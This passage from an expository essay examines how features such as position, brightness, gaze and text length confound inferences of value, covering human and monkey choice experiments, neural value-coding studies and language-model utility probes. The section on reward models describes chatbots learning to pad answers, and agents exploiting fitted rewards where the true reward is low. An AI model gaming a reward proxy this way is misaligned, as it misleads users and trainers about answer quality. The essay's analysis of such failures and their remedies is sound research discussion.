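Averaging the log odds assumes that the slot has the same effect on every pair. Suppose instead that an agent takes the first item without reading the list on 30 per cent of trials, and otherwise chooses by value. With the same true gap of 0.5, item 1 wins 74 per cent of the time when it comes first and 44 per cent when it comes second, and averaging the log odds gives 0.38. An agent with a fixed lean towards the first slot could produce the same two percentages, because each explanation has two adjustable numbers and can fit both exactly. A pair with a much larger gap would distinguish them.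 The careless agent chooses the second item on at most 70 per cent of trials, however good that item is, while an agent with a fixed lean will choose it almost every time if it is good enough.

Language models also have position biases, and it is easy to ask them about each pair of options in both orders. Changing the order does not remove the effect of a feature that always accompanies the same option, such as the red picture that always signals cherry juice.

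### Brightness, exposure and a button press

In *Perceptual salience influences food choices independently of health and taste preferences* (2020), Dai, Cone and Moher asked 50 people online to rate the taste of 32 foods on a five-point scale. Each person then made 200 choices between pictures of a healthy food and a junk food whose ratings differed by one point. For half of the choices, they showed one picture at full brightness and left the other at 30 per cent. People chose the healthy food 53 per cent of the time when it was the bright one, 50 per cent when neither was bright, and 47 per cent when the junk food was bright.

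Taste mattered far more than brightness. People chose the healthy food 71 per cent of the time when they had rated it tastier and 29 per cent when they had rated the junk food tastier. Brightness had about the same effect in both cases, equivalent in log odds to roughly a seventh of a rating point. An observer who always showed bright apples and dim cupcakes would overestimate the value of apples by that amount. Some of the effect may not be due to salience, because a dim picture is also harder to make out. The choices were hypothetical, so they count as stated preferences.

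Salience can matter more when people have to hurry. *Relative Visual Saliency Differences Induce Sizable Bias in Consumer Choice*, by Mormann, Navalpakkam and colleagues, reports three experiments with real food choices in which salience influenced rapid choices more than preferences did. The bias grew when people had another mental task to do, and it was particularly large when they had no strong preference between the foods. The logit rule predicts this last result, because adding 1 to the log odds of choosing an option raises a 50 per cent chance to 73 per cent, but a 95 per cent chance only to 98.

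Exposure time also affects choice. In *Biasing simple choices by manipulating relative visual attention* (2008), Armel, Beaumel and Rangel controlled how long people looked at each of two items. People were 6 to 11 per cent more likely to choose an appealing item when they saw it for longer, typically 900 milliseconds instead of 300, but 7 per cent less likely to choose an unappealing item with longer exposure. So longer exposure, unlike the first slot, doesn't give every item a bonus.

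Brightness and exposure affect a choice while the agent is making it, whereas *cue-approach training* changes choices in advance. *Mechanisms of Choice Behavior Shift Using Cue-approach Training* describes the original version, in which people watched pictures of snacks and pressed a button whenever they heard a tone. The tone always accompanied the same quarter or so of the snacks. Nobody received a reward for pressing, yet people later chose those snacks more often than others they had initially liked just as much.

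Salomon, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2018), in *The Cue-Approach Task as a General Mechanism for Long-Term Non-Reinforced Behavioral Change*, extended this to faces, abstract patterns and emotional photographs in ten experiments with 255 people. They first ranked 60 items for each person, using bids for snacks and choices between pairs for everything else. During 40 minutes of training, pictures appeared one at a time for one second each. For some pictures, a cue came about three quarters of a second after the picture appeared, so people had to respond quickly. People then chose between two items of similar initial rank, only one of which had been cued.

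In the first of two experiments with faces, people chose the cued face 52 per cent of the time for well-liked faces and 57 per cent for the others. In the second, they chose it about 69 per cent of the time. For abstract patterns in the longer version of the training, the rates were 62 and 67 per cent, and still 61 per cent six months later among the 16 of 25 people who returned. An unpleasant noise also worked as a cue, so people were not simply transferring a liking for the sound to the snack. Training had no reliable effect on choices between disturbing photographs.

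The researchers cued one of two sets of items with the same average rank, so earlier preferences can't explain the result. But an observer who saw only the test would have no sign of the cueing, because the two pictures would be equally bright and no tone would sound. To that observer, the cued item would appear to be worth more.

### Looking as a multiplier

The opposite effects of exposure on appealing and unappealing items suggest that attention multiplies value. The *attentional drift-diffusion model*, which Krajbich, Armel and Rangel published in 2010, makes this idea exact. A person choosing between two snacks builds up a running total of evidence, x, that starts at zero. They choose the left snack if x reaches +1 and the right one if it reaches −1. At each moment x changes by

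d(r_left − θ × r_right) + noise, while they look left, and

d(θ × r_left − r_right) + noise, while they look right.

Here r is a snack's rating, d sets the speed, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of the snack the person is not looking at. In the original fit, θ was 0.3, which reduces that value by 70 per cent.

Suppose the left snack has a rating of 4 and the right one 5. If the person looks at each for the same amount of time, x drifts towards the right snack at an average rate of 0.65d. If they spend 60 per cent of the time looking left, the drift almost disappears, and they will choose each snack about half the time. An observer who doesn't record gaze will conclude that the snacks are equally valuable. If both snacks are rated −4, looking left pushes x towards the *right* snack, which matches what happened with unappealing items.

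In *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) tested two further predictions of the model that Krajbich helped create. In the model, looking left moves x at a rate of 2.8d when both snacks are rated 4, but only 0.7d when both are rated 1, so the snack that a person looks at last should have a bigger advantage when both snacks are good. In four data sets, this advantage stayed the same or shrank. The model also implies that people who choose the snack they rated lower have usually looked at it for an especially long time. Data from six studies showed no such difference.

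One proposal is that gaze partly follows the decision. On this account, once a person settles on a snack, their eyes move to it before they press the key. A model in which gaze has no effect on choice reproduced the tendency to choose the last item viewed. It also correctly predicted that people would look at the chosen snack even more just after pressing the key.

Gaze of this kind can look like a strong influence on choice. Suppose a utility gap of 1 leads a person to choose snack A 73 per cent of the time, and on 90 per cent of trials they are looking at the snack they choose, whichever it is, when they press the key. In a logit fit that includes the last look, it will appear to add 2.2 to the log odds, more than twice the effect of the real difference in value. The term for the first slot had the same mathematical form, but the experimenter decided which option went in that slot.

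The account in which gaze only follows the decision is also incomplete. On trials with two or three looks, people who looked longer at the first snack were more likely to choose it, which this account does not predict. The attentional model did not fit all the data either, even with the gaze shift after the decision added. Experiments that manipulate attention do find an effect on choice, but in a meta-analysis that Zylberberg and colleagues cite, the effect is only 2 to 4 percentage points from an even split, much less than a 70 per cent discount would suggest. Bhatnagar and Orquin (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis On the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice*, called causality an open question even after years of research.

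Researchers also disagree about what attention multiplies. In most experiments people choose the snack they want, so the more valuable snack is also the one they are trying to pick. Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* by asking 31 hungry people to pick either the snack they would like to eat or the one they would rather avoid. People looked longer at the more valuable snack when picking one to eat, and at the less valuable snack when picking one to avoid. In both cases, they tended to select whichever snack they had looked at longer. Another 32 people behaved the same way when they had to find the circle with more dots or the one with fewer.

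Sepulveda and colleagues conclude that attention amplifies evidence relevant to the goal rather than value itself. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest a simpler possibility, that people look at what they have already decided to select. But when Sepulveda and colleagues left out the last two looks of each trial, the result held, and gaze began to favour the relevant snack about a second into the trial. Looking at the chosen snack only at the very end would not explain that. On either account, an observer who treated longer looks as a sign of higher value would rank the snacks in reverse order in the "dislike" version.

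Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value*, defend the older view. They object to using gaze as a measure of attention, since people can attend to something without looking at it, and may look at an option because they already prefer it, just as they reach for what they choose. In their first study, a red dot flashed briefly on one side of the screen before two fields of flickering dots appeared. One group chose the field that they expected to pay more at the next instant, and the other judged which field had more dots on average. Attention affected the first group's choices more, which suggests that it affects value as well as perception. But the first group earned a single random draw from the field they chose, while the second earned its average, so the groups also differed in their exposure to risk.

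Part of the effect of attention may come from missing information. Caltech's *Peripheral Visual Information Affects Choice* reports that, in an experiment, hiding the item a person was not looking at doubled the attentional bias. Someone who cannot see an option has little information about it to compare with the one in view. If missing information accounts for much of θ, the discount will depend on the screen layout, so a θ estimated with both items visible should not be used to correct choices from a web shop that shows one product at a time.

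### When the pull is a preference

Bault and Rusconi (2020), in *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices*, conclude from the exposure experiments that people are biased towards what they have viewed longest over what they genuinely prefer. This conclusion requires a standard of genuine preference that does not come from the choices themselves. To distinguish nudges from marketing, they use people's declared intentions. Whether a display supports a dieter's plan, for example, depends on whether it steers the dieter towards fruit or cake. This standard is reasonable for people who have made a plan, but it can't be applied to a monkey or to someone choosing between two kinds of crisps.

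On Thoma's behavioural reading, if moving the crisps to the first slot changes the choice, then "crisps in the first slot" and "crisps in the second slot" are different options, and the agent prefers one to the other. This reading is consistent and correctly predicts choices from the same list. But an observer who wants to predict what the agent will take from a cupboard needs to know how much the agent values the crisps regardless of slot.

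One useful test is whether the agent gets the feature along with the option. Someone who buys a red car will own a red car, so the colour may be part of its value, but someone who picks crisps from a bright picture gets the same crisps as someone who picks them from a dim one. Position is sometimes harder to classify. A shopper may avoid the bottom shelf because bending down is uncomfortable, which is a real preference about effort. A diner may order the first dish on the menu because she assumes that the kitchen puts its best dish there. Her choice then reflects a belief, and it should change if she learns that the order is random. If she still favours the first dish after learning this, but stops favouring it when she takes more time to choose, the effect is probably a bias.

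Cue-approach training is the hardest case. People picked the cued snacks for real consumption, and in one experiment they still favoured the better-liked ones about two months later. On the behavioural reading, they have acquired a new preference. On Hausman's, they have done so only if they now judge those snacks to be better, which we can't tell from their choices. The fitted value is right for predicting what they will take, but whether they enjoy the snacks more is a separate question.

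### Reward models that prefer long answers

Engineers who train chatbots face the same problem. They collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and use them, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, to fit a *reward model*, a neural network that scores each answer. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. But answers also differ in length, headings and bullet points, and any of these may affect the score.

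Length can affect a reward model's scores even if the raters don't care about it. Suppose raters always pick the correct answer, and the correct answer is the longer one in 80 per cent of pairs. A reward model that scored only length would agree with them 80 per cent of the time, on both training and held-out pairs. Researchers call this error *causal confusion*, in which the model relies on something that accompanies the cause of the raters' choices instead of the cause itself. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to pad its answers without making them more correct. If the raters are drawn to long answers, as people were to bright pictures, the reward model will learn that bias even from data in which length and correctness are unrelated.

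Tien, He and colleagues (2023) reported in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that rewards fitted to preference comparisons predicted held-out comparisons well, but simulated agents trained on those rewards performed poorly. Training drove the agents into situations that the comparisons had not covered, where the fitted reward was high and the true reward was low. Irrelevant features, noisy preferences and incomplete information about the situation all made the problem worse. In the same year, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues reported in *A Long Way to Go* that a reward based on response length alone could reproduce most of the improvement that language models gained from training on human preferences.

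One remedy is to estimate the effect of length and subtract it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) did this for a benchmark in which a language model judges chatbots' answers. They modelled the judge's choices with a logistic regression that included the difference in length, then predicted what the judge would have chosen if the answers had been equally long. The corrected ranking correlated at 0.98 with a ranking based on human votes, up from 0.94. But the voters may also have favoured long answers, so closer agreement with them doesn't prove that the correction was the right size.

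Another remedy is to change the training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Models trained to predict preferences favoured the answer with more of the feature in over 60 per cent of cases, and their choices differed from people's about 40 per cent of the time. Further training on pairs designed to counter these biases reduced the disagreement from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent without reducing overall performance on a standard benchmark.

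*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains a reward model on two kinds of artificial answer pairs. The model learns to respond to the difference when the answers differ in a quality that should matter, such as accuracy, and to score them equally when they differ mainly in style. The method raised average accuracy on the same benchmark by up to 5.4 per cent. But a language model supplies the list of qualities that should matter, so any mistake in the list carries over into the reward.

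None of these methods should remove the whole effect of length. A longer answer to a medical question may include a warning that the shorter one omits, and a rater who wants the warning has a good reason to prefer the longer answer. Comparing an answer with a padded version of itself gives a better estimate of length bias than comparing long answers with short ones.

### Separating the feature from the value

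Counterbalancing means showing the options equally often in each arrangement. Colas (2017), in *Value-based decision making via sequential sampling with hierarchical competition and attentional modulation*, used ten combinations of food ratings and balanced the side of the better food within each one. Another data set in the paper came from an experiment in which the better food was deliberately placed on the same side in 90 per cent of the trials in one block, and people learned a slight bias towards that side. Failing to counterbalance can therefore create a position bias as well as leave an existing one in place.

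Counterbalancing cannot separate an option from a feature that always comes with it, as blue came with the fatty milkshake. It can also fail if the experimenter balances the order only across people. Suppose half of the participants favor the option on the left, half favor the option on the right, and each sees a given pair in only one order. These biases average to zero, but the fitted values are wrong for every individual. Showing each person both orders solves this, unless they remember their first answer and repeat it.

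When a feature cannot be balanced, the observer can add it to the choice rule as a covariate:

log odds of choosing A = β(u_A − u_B) + c(x_A − x_B),

where x is the amount of the feature, such as an answer's length, and c is its pull. This works only if the feature sometimes varies independently of value. If the better answer is always longer by the same amount, the data cannot divide the credit between them. The formula also assumes that each extra word has the same effect, although the thousandth word may put readers off.

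A covariate should not be something that value affects. When people choose a snack to eat, they look longer at the one they value more. Adding looking time to the formula would therefore attribute part of the effect of value to gaze, and the fitted values would be too close together. Correcting for the position of each snack's picture is safer than correcting for looking time, because the experimenter sets the position.

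Randomizing the feature avoids this difficulty, because a feature assigned by chance cannot result from the option's value. Dai and colleagues did this with brightness, and reward modellers can do it by padding randomly chosen answers. But the experimenter has to think of the feature first, and changing it may change something else. Dimming a picture makes the food harder to recognise, and padding an answer may make it clearer or more tedious. Randomization also shows how much the feature affects choices, but not whether the agent values it. A rater who consistently picks the padded answer may be judging by length without reading closely, or may like a more leisurely explanation.

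## Internal signals that track the stimulus instead of its value

If an observer cannot tell from a monkey's choices whether it likes cherry juice or red pictures, they might look for the answer in its brain. The usual method is to fit a value function to the agent's choices, then search for an internal signal that rises and falls with the fitted values. In monkeys, researchers mostly look at the firing rates of single neurons. In people, they use a scanner to track blood flow in different parts of the brain. In language models, they look at the *activations*, the numbers the network computes between reading a text and producing a reply.

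### O'Doherty's objection

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, used this method with monkeys that chose between juices in varying amounts. They inferred the relative value of the juices from the monkeys' trade-offs and found orbitofrontal cells whose firing tracked that value. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* describes a linear relation between firing rates and behaviourally defined values as powerful evidence that choosing involves computing values.

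Such cells could also help to explain biases. People and monkeys tend to favour the second of two options shown in sequence. Their choices don't show whether an offer gains value by coming second or whether the bias enters later, during the comparison. Researchers could check whether the cells respond more to an offer when it comes second, but this only works if the cells really encode the value of each offer.

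In *The problem with value*, O'Doherty (2014) argues that showing that a neural response encodes value is often hard, because a response that correlates with value may have another cause. The pictures for cherry juice and apple juice look different and lead a monkey to expect different tastes. A cell might signal that cherry is coming without signaling how good cherry is, which O'Doherty calls outcome-identity coding. His other alternatives are the information in a picture, the bodily reactions and movements that a reward causes, and salience or attention. Hayden and Niv add the picture's identity, how surprising it is, and what the animal can learn from it about the state of the task. Attention, motivation and movement need separate experiments, because value causes them. The identities of the picture and the outcome are stimulus confounds, so an experimenter can in principle vary them independently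 of value.

### How often an arbitrary cell looks like a value cell

Suppose a cell responds to pictures in a way that has nothing to do with value. It fires at a different rate for each picture, and every ranking of the pictures by firing rate is equally likely. Three pictures can have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 rankings. In one of them the firing rate rises with value, and in another it falls with value. Researchers accept both patterns as value coding, so the cell will look like a value cell one time in three. With n pictures the chance is

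2 / n!

which is 1 in 12 for four pictures and 1 in 60 for five. In a sample of 200 such cells, about 67 would appear to follow value with three pictures, 17 with four and 3 with five.

Hayden and Niv think that some reported value signals could have arisen in this way. In the orbitofrontal cortex, some cells fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relation to value. Many cells respond most or least to an option of middling value. We would expect these patterns if the cells encoded each option's identity and the experimenter had used only a few options. The patterns don't exclude a value code, which could also use both cells that fire more as value rises and cells that fire less.

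A common statistical test is easier to pass than a strict ranking. Researchers often fit a straight line to a cell's firing rate against value and ask whether the slope differs from zero. If three pictures have values of 1, 2 and 3 and appear equally often, the slope is

(rate for picture 3 − rate for picture 1) / 2,

so the response to the middle picture has no effect on it. A cell that fires 4, 10 and 6 times a second for the three pictures has a slope of 1. If its rate varies between trials with a standard deviation of 4, then 100 trials with each picture will put that slope about three standard errors above zero. The researcher would report a cell that encodes value, although it fires most for the middle option. More trials would make the result look stronger, because they reduce the noise in the slope but don't add any pictures.

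Using more pictures helps identify a cell that tracks the stimulus instead of its value only if the cell's responses to the pictures are arbitrary. If the height of a bar shows how much juice is on offer, a cell that fires more for taller bars will track value perfectly, however many bars are used.

Reading many cells at once does not avoid the problem. Hayden and Niv discuss an experiment by Erin Rich and Joni Wallis (2016), who showed monkeys pictures for four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 ml, with two pictures for each amount. A classifier could tell from orbitofrontal recordings which amount was on offer more often than chance. But a classifier can tell four categories apart without putting them in order, so it could succeed even if the cells had four unrelated patterns for four kinds of drop. Training the classifier on one picture for each amount and testing it on the other would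 rule out a code for the pictures, but the cells could still be encoding the drops themselves instead of their value. A stricter test would be to fit a value scale to three of the amounts and see whether it places the fourth correctly.

### Changing the value of an unchanged picture

The most direct remedy is to change an option's value without changing what the agent sees. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues did this in their satiety experiment by letting two monkeys drink. Each option was a bundle of two liquids, and the heights of two bars showed the amounts. Early in one session, a monkey was indifferent between 0.6 ml of blackcurrant juice alone and a bundle of 0.1 ml of blackcurrant and 0.3 ml of grape, so the 0.3 ml of grape was worth 0.5 ml of blackcurrant. As the monkey drank, the bundle had to contain more and more blackcurrant for the monkey to choose it half the time. The grape juice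 had lost value, although the bars showing its amount had not changed.

A monkey that has had enough grape juice may refuse it altogether when it can have something else, which leaves no indifference point to measure. The bundles solved this problem by letting both options contain some of the less sating juice. The experimenter can then always add a little more of it to make up for the grape juice's lost value.

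Orbitofrontal responses that reflected the value of the chosen bundle changed with the exchange rate while the researchers were recording from the same cells. A cell that encoded the heights of the bars should have kept responding as before. Tiredness is a weak explanation for the monkeys' behaviour, because the liquids did not all lose value equally. Across 74,659 choices by two monkeys among eight pairs of liquids, water and grape, strawberry, mango and apple juice lost value relative to blackcurrant, but peach juice gained. The monkeys also licked for less time in anticipation of grape juice as the session went on, while their licking for blackcurrant hardly changed.

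Lopatina, McDannald and colleagues (2015), in *Lateral orbitofrontal neurons acquire responses to upshifted, downshifted, or blocked cues*, raise the subtler objection that what an agent wants may affect how it perceives an outcome's features. Hot chocolate, for example, may taste different after skiing than on a beach. A cell that encodes the taste of grape juice might therefore change its response as the monkey becomes sated. This possibility is difficult to rule out, but the more closely the supposed taste signal follows the exchange rate, the harder it is to distinguish from a signal of the taste's current value.

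Satiety changes value slowly. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) looked for changes in value from one trial to the next. They trained two monkeys for several years on a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak auction. One of three abstract pictures showed the monkey how much juice was for sale. The monkey then moved a lever to bid part of a 1.2 ml water budget, and a computer drew the price at random.

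The monkeys bid more for larger amounts of juice, but their bids for the same amount also varied. Bids for the three amounts varied together, which would be unlikely if the monkeys had just moved the lever carelessly. Hill and colleagues recorded from 268 cells that they classified as dopamine neurons, which lie in the midbrain and respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. In 73 of them, the response to the picture correlated with the bid.

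That correlation alone proves little, because bids rise with volume and a cell that tracked volume would also correlate with them. Better evidence is that the responses still followed the bids when the picture and the promised volume stayed the same, and were similar when the monkey made similar bids for different volumes. A cell that encodes the picture could not produce this pattern. The activity of as few as twenty neurons was enough to predict the bids accurately.

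Some changes in the bids may not have reflected changes in the value of the juice. The bids also depended on where the cursor started and whether the monkey had won the last time that amount of juice was offered, neither of which has an obvious connection to how good the juice is. The monkeys also bid more as they drank more over the session. Since they bid with water, the water might have lost value faster than the juice. A bid reflects the value of juice relative to water, so it rises when juice becomes more valuable or water becomes less valuable. A cell that encodes the absolute value of the juice should respond more only when the juice becomes more valuable. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could give the monkey extra water before some sessions and check whether the cell's response to the juice picture rises along with the bids.

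### People who value the same offer differently

Researchers can also keep the stimulus fixed by comparing people. For *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice* (2007), Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher scanned people choosing between $20 now and larger amounts later, and fitted a hyperbola with discount rate k to each person's choices. An offer of $40 in 30 days is worth about $20 now to someone with a k of 0.033 and about $35 to someone with a k of 0.005. Both see the same offer, so a brain region that responded only to the offer should respond the same way in both.

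Kable and Glimcher compared how steeply brain activity fell as the delay grew with how steeply value fell in the same person's choices. The two matched in several regions, including the ventral striatum (deep in the brain) and the medial prefrontal cortex (behind the middle of the forehead). Activity also fell more steeply in people who discounted the future more steeply.

This comparison is a stronger test than correlating brain activity with value in each person separately. Every participant values $100 more than $25 at the same delay, so a region that responded only to the amount of money would correlate with subjective value in everybody. But its activity would not track differences in patience, because patient and impatient people saw the same amounts. To distinguish a response to value from a response to amount, researchers can check whether a person's own k describes their brain activity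 better than somebody else's k does.

People who differ in patience may also differ in how closely they attend to late payments, so the comparison rules out the stimulus as an explanation but not attention or other things that vary with value. A scanner also measures the combined activity of many cells. A region's combined activity could track subjective value even if no single cell did, as long as some cells tracked amount, others tracked delay, and the relative strength of the two signals varied with each person's patience.

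### Different pictures with the same value

The opposite remedy is to vary the stimulus and keep value constant. Indifference curves supply many suitable options, because a monkey values all the bundles on one curve equally. A cell that encodes value should respond equally to all of them and differently to bundles on a higher or lower curve.

*Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* reports recordings from 694 neurons in monkeys, each tested with an average of 15 bundles of two juices. Of these neurons, 441 responded to some part of the task. To count as encoding preference, a cell's response had to depend on both juices, rise or fall steadily from one indifference curve to the next, and show no significant difference between bundles on the same curve. Some cells passed all three tests. One of them responded most to a bundle that was on a higher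 curve than two others but had less blackcurrant juice than one and less grape juice than the other. If the cell had encoded the amount of a single juice, its response to that bundle would have fallen between its responses to the other two.

A cell could still pass by adding the heights of the two bars, perhaps giving one more weight. The shape of the indifference curves makes it possible to test this. With suitable weights, three bundles on a straight line have the same total height. But indifference curves often bend towards the origin, so a mixed bundle in the middle of the line lies on a higher curve than the lopsided bundles at its ends. The monkeys preferred the mixed bundle, and the cell responded more to it than to the others. This is good evidence against a simple response to the bars, since a weighted sum of their heights would not be highest for the middle bundle.

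The requirement of no significant difference within a curve is the weakest of the tests. A noisy cell, or one with few trials, can meet it even if its responses do differ. The researchers kept cells with more than 15 trials for each bundle, which is enough to detect a large difference but could easily miss a small one. A better test would limit how much the response may vary within a curve, relative to the difference between curves, and require evidence that the cell stays below that limit. Other cells responded to only one of the two juices, and their responses followed the indifference curves only when the researchers combined them. An agent can therefore apparently carry information about a bundle's value without each cell carrying it.

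### Quantity, probability and taste

McDannald's group suggested in an article that features of the outcome might account for apparent value signals in several studies. In a later *Correction*, McDannald, Esber and colleagues (2014) acknowledge that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had argued against explanations based on features of the juice, and they describe that argument as by far the most powerful one in favour of abstract value.

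If a monkey values 1 ml of cherry juice as much as 2 ml of apple, a cell that encodes value should gain twice as many spikes from an extra millilitre of cherry as from an extra millilitre of apple. In a session with juices whose exchange rate is 3, the ratio should be 3. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad compared the ratio of these increases with the exchange rate in each session and found that the two were correlated. Cells that encode taste would produce this correlation only if the strength of their response varied with preference from session to session. That could happen if both depend on, say, sweetness, since monkeys may prefer sweeter juices and cells may respond to them more strongly. Sweetness could not explain why the firing ratio and the exchange rate both changed from one day to the next with the same two juices, so those sessions would be more informative.

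Cells that encode the value of only one juice pose a different problem. If a monkey's taste for apple juice stays steady within a session, the juice's value to the monkey rises with its volume, so a cell that encodes value behaves just like one that encodes volume. Raghuraman and Padoa-Schioppa (2014), in *Integration of Multiple Determinants in the Neuronal Computation of Economic Values*, addressed this by varying the probability of getting the juice as well as its amount.

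Suppose a monkey that likes to gamble treats a 50 per cent chance of 2 ml as equal to 1.2 ml for certain (the numbers are invented). A cell that encodes volume should respond to the gamble as it does to 2 ml for certain. A cell that encodes the average amount should respond as it does to 1 ml, and a cell that encodes subjective value should respond as it does to 1.2 ml. Varying the probability easily separates volume from value. Separating the average amount from value is harder, since the two predictions here differ by only 0.2 ml, and it is impossible in an animal that is indifferent to risk. The test therefore works best in animals that strongly seek or avoid risk, particularly if their attitude to risk changes between sessions while the offers stay the same. Raghuraman and Padoa-Schioppa concluded that the cells they recorded combine the different determinants into a value.

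### Cells that follow the outcome

Some experiments that looked directly for outcome identity in the orbitofrontal cortex have found it. Miriam Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2013) scanned people while they looked at pictures that predicted different foods. The experimenters made the foods about equally valuable and paired each with two pictures. A brain region tends to respond less when it encodes the same thing twice in a row. Part of the orbitofrontal cortex responded less when two successive pictures predicted the same food, even if the pictures were different.

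Hayden and Niv cite this as a case in which activity in a supposed value region turned out to correlate with identity instead. But the foods were equally valuable, so the experiment could detect a code for identity without ruling out one for value. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad also reported cells that signalled which juice the monkey had chosen, alongside cells that signalled value. So the region encodes identity, and the dispute is about whether it also encodes value.

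Lopatina and colleagues tested this with a Pavlovian method called *unblocking*. They first taught 18 thirsty rats that an odour meant a medium-sized drop of flavoured milk. Then they followed that odour with one of three new ones, each paired with a larger drop, a smaller drop or the usual drop. The rats learned nothing from the odour paired with the usual drop, because the original odour had already led them to expect it. Later, when the experimenters presented the new odours without milk, the rats waited longest at the well after the odour for "larger" and left soonest after the odour for "smaller", so they had learned the difference.

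Sixty neurons in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex responded to the odour for a larger drop. If they encoded value, they should have responded less to the odour for an unchanged drop and even less to the odour for a smaller one. Only 5 of the 60 did, no more than expected by chance. Nineteen responded only to the "larger" odour, 16 responded to "larger" and "smaller" but not to "unchanged", and 10 responded to all three new odours. A cell that responds equally to the "larger" and "smaller" odours may be signalling that something about the reward will change, which is closer to O'Doherty's informational coding than to value.

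The group's previous experiment fits this pattern. In that study, a new odour signalled milk of a different flavour that the rats valued about as much as the old flavour. Orbitofrontal cells responded to this odour as strongly as to one that signalled extra milk.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that lateral orbitofrontal cells in rats mainly encode abstract value. They are weaker evidence about monkeys choosing between juices. The recordings come from the first two days of learning, and Lopatina and colleagues limit their conclusion to early learning. Each trial also offered only one drop, so the rats had nothing to choose between and may have had no reason to put the drops on a scale of value. The study's definition of a value cell required a statistically significant difference at each step, so it is much stricter than a test for a sloping line. Applied to the monkeys'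 cells, it would probably reject some that do encode value but respond noisily. But a line through the average response of these 60 neurons would have sloped upwards, because they fired most for the larger drop, and it would have hidden that they did not distinguish between the unchanged drop and the smaller one.

### Adding two offers together

Hayden and Niv propose a test that an identity code should fail. The experimenter teaches a monkey that one picture means 0.05 ml of juice and another means 0.10 ml, then shows it two offers of 0.05 ml together, in a combination it has never seen. If the cells encode value, their response to the pair should resemble their response to the single offer of 0.10 ml. If they encode identity, there is no reason to expect this resemblance. The combination must be new because, with enough training, the monkey could learn the pair as a single picture. The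 experimenter also needs to record from many cells at once to get enough data from a single trial.

The test requires only that the pair of 0.05 ml drops and the single 0.10 ml offer give the monkey the same amount to drink. Value need not grow in proportion to volume. The second drop may add less value than the first, and the cells need not fire twice as much for the pair as for one drop. But a monkey that doesn't understand that it will receive both drops will value the pair at less than 0.10 ml, and the cells should then respond less too. The experimenter should therefore check that the monkey is indifferent between the pair and the single offer before looking at any neurons.

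Hayden and Niv don't discuss that a cell that encodes the volume of juice would also pass the test, since two drops of 0.05 ml contain as much juice as one of 0.10 ml. Pairing different juices would rule this out. If choices show that a new combination of cherry and apple juice is worth the same as a certain amount of grape juice, a cell that encodes value should respond similarly to both, even if their volumes differ.

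Hayden and Niv wrote in 2021 that, as far as they knew, nobody had run the additivity test. The recordings with bundles of blackcurrant and grape juice come closest to the two-juice version of the test, since some cells responded similarly to different mixtures of equal value. But the monkeys had long experience with the bars, and the researchers selected the cells because they responded this way. A proper test would use single juices to identify the cells, then predict their responses to mixtures the monkey had never seen.

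Hayden and Niv also ask that a value signal stay the same when preference changes but economic worth does not. Cue-approach training should provide such a case. They report that orbitofrontal activity changes after this training, and take this as evidence that it does not encode economic value. On the behavioural reading of preference, however, the training has made the snacks worth more, so a value signal should change too. Hayden and Niv recognise that there is no measure of worth independent of choice that could settle the matter, and compare this to the lack of a fixed frame of reference in relativity. Their additivity test is more useful because it does not depend on settling this dispute.

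### Texts as stimuli

Researchers now apply the same method to language models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika, Xuwang Yin and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes described in short texts and fitted Thurstone's model to the choices. They then trained *linear probes* on the models' activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, and they chose the weights to bring each text's sum as close as possible to its fitted utility. The probes predicted utilities better in larger models.

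Here the stimulus is the text, and activations contain a great deal of information about it. If a researcher has 500 texts and 5,000 activations for each, a probe can match any 500 numbers exactly, including random ones, unless some of the activation patterns are redundant. A probe with this many weights will therefore always succeed on its training texts, whereas a neuron with arbitrary responses to five pictures follows value only one time in 60. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this problem by also training probes on randomly assigned labels. If a probe learns those just as easily, its success with the real labels is weak evidence of what the network encodes.

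Testing the probe on new texts removes this problem but leaves the stimulus confound. Most models will prefer "a patient recovers" to "a patient dies", but the words also differ in pleasantness. A probe that had found a direction for pleasant language would predict the utilities of new texts quite well. The network would need to encode pleasantness to write film reviews, whether or not pleasantness affected its choices.

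*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2026) describes patterns of activation that correspond to emotion concepts. The model also chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, some attractive and others repugnant, such as helping to defraud elderly people. Patterns for positive emotions were more active when the model read about activities it preferred. But a description of fraud is unpleasant for any reader, so some correlation would be likely even in a network that had no preferences between the activities.

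The remedies from neuroscience carry over fairly directly. A researcher can change an option's value without changing its text by telling the model to play a character who hates music, then having it choose again between a concert and a walk. A probe trained before the instruction should predict the new choices without retraining. This corresponds to satiety but is less clean, because the instruction is itself text and also changes the activations. To change the text without changing the value, the researcher can paraphrase an option, translate it, or find a sum of money that the model chooses over it half the time. A probe for value should give the money and the option the same score. It should also give a new combination of two options the same score as a single option that the model treats as equal to it.

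The comparison between people can also be made between two models that read the same descriptions but rank them differently. If activations from model B predict model A's utilities as well as A's own activations do, the probe is probably detecting the meaning of the texts, which both models encode. The informative pairs are those on which the models disagree, since agreement about the recovering patient provides almost no evidence. If A prefers the concert and B prefers the walk, a probe that detects A's values should score the concert higher.

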